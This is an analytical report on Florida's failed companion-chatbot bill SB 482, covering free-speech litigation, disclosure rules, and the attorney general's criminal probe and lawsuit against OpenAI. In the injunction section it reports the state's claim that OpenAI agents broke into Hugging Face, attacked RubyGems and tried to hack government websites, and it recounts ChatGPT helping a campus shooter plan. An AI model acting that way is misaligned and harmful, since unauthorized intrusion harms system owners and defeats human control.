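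Trade groups had used the same approach successfully against social media laws. By the end of June 2025, federal trial judges had applied strict scrutiny and blocked laws on minors' use of social media in Mississippi, Ohio, Texas, Utah, California, Arkansas and Georgia. Like SB 482, Mississippi's law requires a parent's consent for every minor. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that its challengers were likely to win, although he agreed to let the law take effect in the meantime.

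### How Florida's social media law survived

The CCIA and NetChoice, another technology trade group, sued over Florida's 2024 law on children's social media accounts. Judge Mark Walker blocked the law in June 2025. He considered it content neutral but too broad, and thought the state should have taught parents to use the controls they already had.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, suspended Walker's order on 25 November 2025 by two votes to one. Attorney General Uthmeier announced on X that the law "will be enforced" (WUSF, 2025). In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, Judge Elizabeth Branch (2025), writing for the majority, agreed with Walker that the law was probably content neutral, because it defined platforms by features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay video rather than by what people posted. She considered *Brown*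 inapplicable because it was a case about content.

Branch also thought the law was narrow enough. It does not restrict 16- and 17-year-olds, and it covers a platform only if at least a tenth of its daily users under 16 average at least two hours a day on it. Children can still look at social media without an account or through a parent's account. Walker had preferred parental controls, but Branch wrote that Florida had found they were not working and did not have to rely on them. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, calling the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face".

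The court heard argument on the full appeal on 10 March 2026, three days before the regular session ended. On 14 October a panel ruled 3 to 0 for the state, finding that the law would probably survive because it "doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary" to protect minors from social media addiction, according to The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026). The judges overturned Walker's injunction and sent the case back to the federal court in Tallahassee. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes their remark that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected", presumably meant to show that the law favors no viewpoint.

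The panel found only that Florida was likely to win, so the state could still lose at trial. But if Perez was referring to this law when he said in February that Florida had not managed "even old-school tech", his complaint was much weaker by October.

### Whether that ruling would have saved the consent rule

Uthmeier had also argued that the social media law only stopped platforms from making contracts with children, which states have long regulated. Branch rejected this argument because the law determined who could speak and listen on certain platforms. SB 482 also treated opening an account as a contract, but that wording would therefore not have exempted it from First Amendment review. Florida would have had to show that the bill was as neutral and narrow as the earlier law.

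| | Social media law | SB 482 |
|---|---|---|
| Minors affected | No accounts under 14; consent at 14 and 15 | Consent for everyone under 18 |
| Services covered | Those with listed addictive features and heavy use by under-16s | Any platform offering a companion chatbot, however little minors use it |
| Use without an account | Allowed | Allowed unless the platform tracks the minor by a unique identifier |
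| Mention of topics | None | Emotional questions; some exclusions depend on mental health, self-harm and sexual material |

SB 482 was milder in one respect than a flat ban on accounts for children under 14, because it would have let parents decide for a child of any age. NetChoice's lawyer, Paul Taske, said after the October ruling that his group wanted parents to stay "in the driver's seat". That objection has some force against a flat ban, but less against SB 482.

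The bill's mention of topics created a greater legal risk. A chatbot knight in a video game could have discussed dragons with a child without a parent's consent, but the game would have lost its exclusion if the knight could also discuss depression. That rule depends on the topic discussed, which is close to the definition of a content-based law that Branch quoted. Florida could have answered that the condition only stopped companion apps from posing as games, and a judge might have accepted that. Senators could have avoided the problem by excluding game characters that retain no memory between sessions.

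The reference to emotional questions is easier to defend because it arguably describes a way of talking rather than a subject. A chatbot can ask how someone feels about a breakup, an exam or a hurricane. Florida's safest argument would have been that a chatbot's memory and show of concern make children attached to it whatever the topic. Leek made that argument harder when he opened the Senate debate with the message Setzer received, because a challenger could have quoted him to show that senators objected to what chatbots say.

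The consent rule had a reasonable chance of surviving in the Eleventh Circuit for children under 16. It was weaker for 16- and 17-year-olds, because the court had praised Florida for leaving that age group unrestricted. The rule would also have been easier to defend if it had covered only services that children use heavily.

A trade group suing over the whole bill would have faced another obstacle. On 15 October, a day after the Florida ruling, the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law requiring a parent's consent for social media accounts under 16 (main passages reproduced in Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026). To get a whole law struck down, a challenger must show that a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional when weighed against the legitimate ones. NetChoice had not even listed all of its members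 that the law covered. SB 482 covered so many kinds of business that such a list would have been very hard to compile, so the bill's excessive breadth might have protected it in court. A company such as OpenAI could have avoided the problem by challenging only how SB 482 applied to its own product.

### Age checks and adults' privacy

Supporters of SB 482 could also have cited *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors have no right to see such material, so Texas could demand proof of age, and that the burden on adults was incidental. The decision helps states defend age checks but does little to justify a consent rule, because most of what a teenager discusses with a chatbot, such as algebra or a quarrel with a friend, is speech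 that minors have a right to hear.

NetChoice calls Florida's social media statute an "ID-for-Speech Law". It objects that people must hand over personal data to access lawful speech, and that the data could attract hackers and predators. Branch acknowledged that age checks burden adults but, following the *Paxton* decision, treated the burden as modest. The objection would have been weaker against SB 482, because the bill had no age check and so would not have burdened adults this way, though that omission was a flaw in other respects.

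Civil liberties groups supported the trade groups in the Florida case. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2025) also lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, LGBT Tech, the Wikimedia Foundation and others. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law, objects to the evidence that judges accept. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for Ohio upheld that state's restrictions on minors' social media use. Masnick complained that the opinion opened with "cherry-picked" horror stories and ignored research showing a more complicated picture (Masnick and Gellis).

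His criticism would apply to SB 482, whose supporters relied heavily on the Setzer case. The best answer, from Branch's opinion, is that intermediate scrutiny gives legislators some latitude in deciding how to protect children. That is a fair defense of a consent rule that imposes a modest burden, but it would be a poor defense of an outright ban.

### Whether the state could require the notices

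A company can object on free-speech grounds to a message the state makes it display, even if the message is true. The main precedent is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which a lawyer advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. Under the decision, a state may make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

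A notice that the user is not talking with a human fits that test well because it is true and undisputed, and Leek defended it as a way to prevent deception. In a 1988 case on charities, the Court struck down a rule making professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money raised had reached the charity, but it said a state could still make them disclose that they were professionals. The AI notice is similar because it also tells people what kind of speaker they are dealing with.

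NetChoice's recent suits concern a different sort of message, the warnings about social media and mental health that several states require. Its complaint against Minnesota called the subject "highly controversial" and a matter of "intense scholarly and social debate" (MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law*, 2026). It told a California court that the state could not make companies "act as a mouthpiece" (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). On 13 November it also sued New York, objecting to "state-scripted" warnings (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). A court had already blocked a similar law in Colorado (Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

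These objections hardly apply to a notice that a chatbot is a machine, but they have some force against the bill's break reminder for minors. "Take a break" is advice, and it implies that continuing would be unwise. Florida could have replied that the reminder made no claim about mental health and was meant only for children. A judge might well have agreed, but the state's defense would have been less certain because the *Zauderer* test covers facts.

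### Whether an hourly notice is too burdensome

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a California rule that required unlicensed pregnancy centers to say in their advertisements that they had no medical license. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word notice, in as many as 13 languages in some counties. The Court thought the notice could drown out the center's own message, and that California had shown only a hypothetical need for the rule.

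An hourly pop-up is a much lighter burden. One dismissible sentence does not drown out an hour of conversation, and it costs almost nothing to display. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit found a different Florida disclosure rule too burdensome because it required social media companies to give a detailed reason every time they removed a post, which they do millions of times. The Supreme Court later set that decision aside on other grounds, but the comparison still helps SB 482. A challenger would have a stronger case if a kitchen speaker had to identify itself as AI before setting every timer.

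Florida would have had more trouble justifying the hourly repetition. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that most users already know they are talking with an AI, and California and New York chose three-hour intervals. But the state would have had to show only that a one-hour interval was reasonably related to preventing deception, not that it was the best choice. The hourly notice would probably have survived, at least for companion chatbots, whose users may come to feel that a person is there.

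The bill's definition of a bot created a separate problem. It closely follows a 2018 California law, but that law applies only to people who use a bot to deceive someone into buying something or voting a certain way. EFF had objected to an earlier, broader version of that law because people also use bots for poetry, satire and political speech, and California's legislators narrowed it in response. SB 482 had no such limit, so a student who ran a bot that jokingly answered messages in the voice of a dead president would have needed the notice too. The *Zauderer* test was designed for commercial speech, and a court would have been much less willing to uphold the notice requirement for satire.

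### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

These objections hold only if a conversation with a chatbot involves protected speech. Character Technologies argued that it does when it asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit. On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case continue. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

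Her ruling was provisional and does not bind other judges. The January settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. A better-prepared company might have persuaded her, since people have a right to receive information even when its source has no rights, and developers make deliberate choices about how their chatbots answer. But no employee of Character Technologies chose the words that Setzer read on his last night, and it is odd to call them the company's message when the company would surely have disowned them.

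In August 2026, a California judge refused to block limits on personalized social media feeds for minors, finding that such feeds are a "mirror" of users' own interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Florida could have made the same argument about companion chatbots, which also adapt to their users. The argument fits feeds better, though, because a feed arranges existing posts while a chatbot writes new sentences.

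The other is the September decision refusing to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification tools. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favored the state. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized the judge for counting xAI's delay against the company, since courts normally treat any loss of free speech as irreparable harm. The criticism is reasonable, but a decision based on delay and the balance of harms offers little guidance on whether a chatbot's conversation is protected.

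A ruling that AI output is not speech would not have ended a challenge to SB 482. A teenager's own messages might still have counted as speech, and the bill would have compelled companies to speak by requiring them to display notices.

### The most and least exposed provisions

The duty to keep companion chatbots from producing sexual material for minors was among the parts of the bill safest from a free-speech challenge. According to the Florida Senate's analysis, the bill's definition covered only patently offensive sexual material that appeals to prurient interest and lacks serious value for minors. The Supreme Court has let states keep such material from children since 1968, and the *Paxton* decision strengthened that position. The rules on closing an account were also fairly safe. The social media law has similar rules for accounts that a child or parent asks to close, and the trade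 groups did not oppose them.

SB 482 would have let parents limit a child's hours but set no limit itself. This would have been safer from a free-speech challenge than a limit set by the state. On 27 February 2026, a federal judge blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day on social media for children under 16 (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*).

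The ban on selling or disclosing personal data risked being struck down on free-speech grounds. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed, because the law singled out marketing and the drug companies that used the records for marketing. The Court suggested that a general privacy law with narrow exceptions would be easier to defend. SB 482 did not single out marketing, but it applied only to AI companies, so a florist who used AI could have objected that a florist who did not was free to share the same list.

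The consent rule was the most vulnerable of the bill's main provisions to a free-speech challenge because it covered teenagers up to age 17 and had exclusions that depended on topic. Parents' right to copies of every conversation would have added to the risk because it could discourage teenagers from asking lawful questions and because the Eleventh Circuit has approved no comparable provision in the social media law. Florida would also have struggled to explain why the bill's less intrusive alerts were not enough.

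## The attorney general's cases and the new legislative leaders

Attorney General Uthmeier, whose department would have enforced SB 482, used existing laws to open a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and to sue the company in June. In September he proposed a new criminal law that would be harsher than anything in the bill.

### The criminal investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, the 20-year-old suspect, had exchanged messages with ChatGPT minutes before the shooting. According to Orlando Weekly, the chatbot told him how to operate a shotgun and a Glock handgun, when the campus was busiest, and how Florida punishes school shooters. It also predicted how many deaths would bring national media attention.

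Uthmeier announced the investigation a year later, a few days before DeSantis's 22 April press conference. That month he widened it to cover the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, as Perry reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). The suspect in that case allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbors could hear a gunshot, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The investigation was still open in September.

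DeSantis cited the FSU shooting as a reason to pass SB 482, but the bill's parental controls and alerts would not have applied to Ikner, who was an adult. At most, the bill would have required a notice, repeated hourly, that he was not talking with a human.

Prosecutors may also find it difficult to establish what crime OpenAI could have committed. A person who helps with a crime is usually guilty only if he meant to help, and nobody at OpenAI read Ikner's questions and chose the answers. OpenAI has made a related argument in asking federal courts to dismiss three private suits over the shooting. It argues that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

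That argument is persuasive for any single answer, since a visitor might ask when campus is busiest and a new gun owner might ask how a Glock works. It is much less persuasive for the whole sequence. Uthmeier says the questions should at least have prompted an alert to police, who could then have assessed the threat themselves. A human clerk who heard them all in one sitting would probably have called someone. But a system's failure to detect a pattern looks more like negligence than a crime, unless prosecutors find that managers knew about such failures and did not fix them. Uthmeier told reporters that his office was looking into what executives knew and how involved they were.

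### The civil suit

The state filed its civil suit against Altman and five OpenAI companies on 1 June in Highlands County, in central Florida. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, Uthmeier accuses the defendants of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. OpenClassActions' *Florida sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* covers each of the complaint's ten counts.

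| Claim | Counts | The state's theory |
|---|---|---|
| FDUTPA | 4 | OpenAI's practices were unfair, unconscionable and deceptive, and it broke federal rules on children's data |
| Negligence and gross negligence | 2 | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care |
| Strict product liability | 2 | ChatGPT is a product with a defective design and inadequate warnings |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 | OpenAI made false claims about safety |
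| Public nuisance | 1 | ChatGPT endangers public health and safety, and a court should end the danger |

The deception claims are the most conventional. The state can compare what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety with what its staff knew, as it might with a carmaker or a drug company. The product claims are riskier because they depend on treating ChatGPT as a product, and in the private suits over the shooting, OpenAI denies that it is one. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls the combination of product liability and public nuisance unusual and says it could set a precedent for regulating chatbots.

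Much of the complaint concerns the same dangers as SB 482. The state describes ChatGPT as "designed to act like a friend" to teenagers and cites the death of Adam Raine, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026). Uthmeier said he wanted OpenAI to pay and to change the program "to ensure there are parental controls", though OpenAI had introduced some the previous September.

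The state wants damages, the surrender of profits, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Decoder reports that Uthmeier threatens penalties in the billions. Each billion would require at least 100,000 violations, which is possible if the court counts each misled user as a violation, since Uthmeier says the product reached millions of Floridians. As with SB 482, the total penalty would depend largely on how the court counts violations.

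An OpenAI spokesperson responded by telling Law360 about the company's newer safeguards, which included a tool that predicts a user's age, default settings for users whose age the company cannot determine, and ways for parents to monitor their children's use. These safeguards are relevant to whether a judge needs to order changes now. They are a weaker defense against penalties for past conduct, because many of the incidents in the complaint involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026.

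The parties spent part of the summer disputing which court should hear the case. A federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). The state had been careful to bring its claim about children's data under FDUTPA rather than directly under the federal privacy law, which probably helped keep the case out of federal court.

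### The request for an injunction

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI while the case continued. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would require OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop misrepresenting its safety, and stop collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. OpenAI would also have to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, and stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The state also objected to the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person.

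Several of these requests are stricter than SB 482. The bill would have let a 16-year-old use ChatGPT with a parent's permission, while the injunction would bar her even if her parents approved. The injunction would also cover replies that pressure a user to stay, which the bill had no rule against. But OpenAI would have a stronger free-speech objection to an order to drop the word "I" than to a pop-up requirement, because the order would control how a chatbot expresses itself much more directly.

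The request about new models rests on a different kind of evidence from the rest of the case. The state cites incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and attacked RubyGems, a coding service. The agents also gained access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal and tried to hack U.S. government websites. These serious failures of control support the claim that OpenAI needs outside checks on what it builds, but they are poor evidence that ChatGPT harms teenagers or that OpenAI deceived Floridians about it.

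The state also argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. The argument is effective in debate but legally weak, because a company can sincerely want a rule that slows the whole industry and still resist an order that stops only that company.

The request is also hard to reconcile with the House's reason for refusing SB 482. Perez objected to one state making AI policy for the country. The bill's chatbot rules would have applied only to Florida residents, but an order against developing new models would affect OpenAI's customers everywhere. A single county judge would decide whether to issue the order.

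### What lawsuits can reach and what the bill could have reached

A lawsuit can address harm that has already happened. SB 482 would have taken effect on 1 July 2026, too late to apply to the FSU shooting or Raine's death. A suit can also protect adults, challenge false claims about safety, and name an executive who approved a harmful feature. FDUTPA applies to ChatGPT whether or not it counts as a companion chatbot, so the state does not have to win the argument over memory and unprompted emotional questions before addressing the harm.

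The bill had the advantage of setting out companies' duties in advance. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to die, and the company doesn't alert her mother. SB 482 would have made that failure a violation if the mother had consented to the account and the company had acted knowingly or recklessly. Under current law, the state must first persuade a court that the company owed the mother an alert. The state could argue that staying silent was negligent or unfair, but it would struggle to prove deception if the company never promised alerts.

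A statute also covers every company at once. If Uthmeier wins an order against OpenAI, a rival app can keep sending a 13-year-old romantic messages until the state investigates and sues it too. On 14 October eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their own trade practices laws. Their suits increase the pressure on OpenAI to settle, but they do not cover other companies either. Those companies may copy whatever terms OpenAI accepts to avoid being sued, which could give Florida children some of the protections in the bill, though later and less reliably.

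The argument for lawsuits over legislation is that a court can look closely at what one company did, while a legislature may write a rule so broad that it covers even a florist. That is a fair criticism of SB 482's data section but not of its alerts. The state could also have used both approaches, because the bill left other legal claims intact.

### Criminal penalties for companies

On 8 September Uthmeier proposed a law under which Florida could prosecute a company whose AI helped someone commit a crime. According to The Capitolist, he said that "a chatbot cannot be charged" but the corporation that designed and trained it can. He had already spent nearly five months investigating OpenAI, so the proposal suggests he doubts that current criminal law is enough.

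Under the test he described, the company must own, control or distribute the AI system, and the system must have participated in a crime. "Practical control" over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings would be enough to meet the first requirement. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* describes the second as a requirement that the company's product "aid or abet" a crime. Companies could face fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, suspension of their business in Florida.

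The biggest problem with the proposal is that Uthmeier's office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend. Without such a requirement, a company could commit a crime because one of its millions of users extracted a harmful answer that its engineers had tried hard to prevent. Uthmeier seems to accept that intent matters, since he asked at the same event, "what intentionality was there?" SB 482's "knowing or reckless" standard is a workable model. Under it, prosecutors could charge a company that knew its chatbot kept helping people plan attacks and did nothing, but not one that made an honest mistake.

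The word "distribute" could also cover companies with little influence over the system. A retailer that puts another firm's chatbot on its website distributes it but cannot retrain it. Developers of models that anyone can download control the training but not what users do afterward, which can include removing the safeguards. A fair law would tie each company's liability to the part of the system it controls.

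OpenAI's argument about factual information applies here too, and companies could raise a First Amendment defense. OpenAI has already raised one against a widow whose husband died at FSU. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that free speech does not protect the company's conduct. Judge Conway's provisional ruling in the Garcia case supports her position, but no appeals court has settled the question.

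A company facing prosecution would also have good reason to report more of its users to police and to refuse many innocent questions, such as one a crime novelist might ask about how long it takes to dispose of a body. Some extra caution is worthwhile if it prevents a shooting, but the Legislature would need to decide how much private conversation it wants companies to pass on. OpenAI said in April that it tries to act on serious risks while balancing "privacy and other civil liberties".

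FOX 35 Orlando reports that, beyond violent crime, Uthmeier also wants to hold AI companies accountable when scammers use their platforms. Perry reports that Uthmeier planned to ask the Florida Board of Medicine to investigate chatbots for practicing medicine without a license, which resembles DeSantis's proposed ban on AI therapy.

The House has been willing to pass some state laws on AI and crime. In March DeSantis signed HB 1159, which made it a second-degree felony to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material. That law punishes the person who makes the images, while Uthmeier's proposal would punish the company that supplies the tool.

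### Garrison and Boyd

Sam Garrison of Fleming Island became Speaker on 17 November and called for urgency on AI in his first speech. He said AI systems might improve themselves so fast that people could no longer understand or control them, and that many in the technology world expected this within a year or two. "Are we AI's tool or is it ours?" he asked, according to The Miami Focal's *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026).

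The article describes the speech as a break with Perez's preference for federal rules. It was certainly a change of tone from April, when Garrison stood beside Perez as they explained why the House would not take up the bill, but Garrison did not promise to pass SB 482. The danger he described concerns how companies build the most advanced systems, which is the danger a single state can do least about. Someone who worries most about runaway AI could consistently want Congress to handle it. Florida could much more easily require parental consent for a companion app.

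Garrison also announced an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee to examine AI and other new technologies and oversee the state's own technology services. It would be a more natural first committee for a chatbot bill than the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee, where both HB 1395 and SB 2-D died. But the new committee could study AI for two years without approving anything, as happened on a smaller scale with Perez's AI week, and Garrison will decide which bills it gets.

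Jim Boyd of Bradenton, the new Senate president, named the cost of living as a top priority but gave few details. Soule's *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* (2026) lists AI among the priorities the two leaders set out for the next two years. Boyd's silence on a particular bill matters less than Garrison's because the Senate has already passed the measure twice and Boyd did not vote against it either time. Kam's *Facing headwinds, Florida GOP leaders prepare for a legislative reset* (2026) reports that the two men had also promised to work together after two turbulent years. If they do, a chatbot bill is less likely to fail because of a quarrel over something else.

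Christine Hunschofsky, the new leader of the House Democrats, sponsored HB 659, the rival companion chatbot bill with referrals to a crisis line. Her predecessor, Driskell, had worried about a patchwork of state rules. Hunschofsky leads 50 of the House's 120 members, the largest Democratic caucus in decades. Republicans can pass an ordinary bill without Democratic votes, but a public records exemption like SB 7030 needs two-thirds of those voting. If every member votes, at least ten Democrats would have to join the Republicans to reach the 80 votes needed to keep the state's investigations of chatbot companies confidential.

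### The next governor and the 2027 session

DeSantis leaves office in January 2027, two months before the regular session begins. Republicans narrowly kept the governor's office in November. Byron Donalds, the candidate Trump backed, had endorsed a light federal standard while agreeing with DeSantis that states need to protect children from AI. Those positions are compatible with a Florida law limited to minors and companion chatbots, but less so with hourly notices for adults or data rules for every business that uses AI.

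Uthmeier said in September that he had discussed his criminal-law proposal with lawmakers and would seek a bill in the session starting in March, unless DeSantis called an earlier session. The House was considering rules that would set earlier filing deadlines and let members rewrite and pass a bill on the same day. The deadlines would leave anyone who revives SB 482 less time to fix its drafting, though the same-day rule would make late compromises easier.

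AI bills will have to compete with a large budget problem for legislators' attention. Voters approved Amendment 3, a property tax cut that could cost local governments an estimated $12 billion. Garrison called it Florida's biggest fiscal challenge in a generation, and legislators expect a special session on it.

The Florida Department of Education may settle one part of SB 482 without the Legislature. In August the department planned an online workshop on guidelines for AI in classrooms, and the guidelines might let parents opt their children in or out, according to Plasencia (2026), in *Florida Department of Education to hold online workshop on AI classroom guidelines*. If the department settles that question, senators could leave the school section out of a new bill and avoid the dispute over which Leek lost Grall's vote in March.
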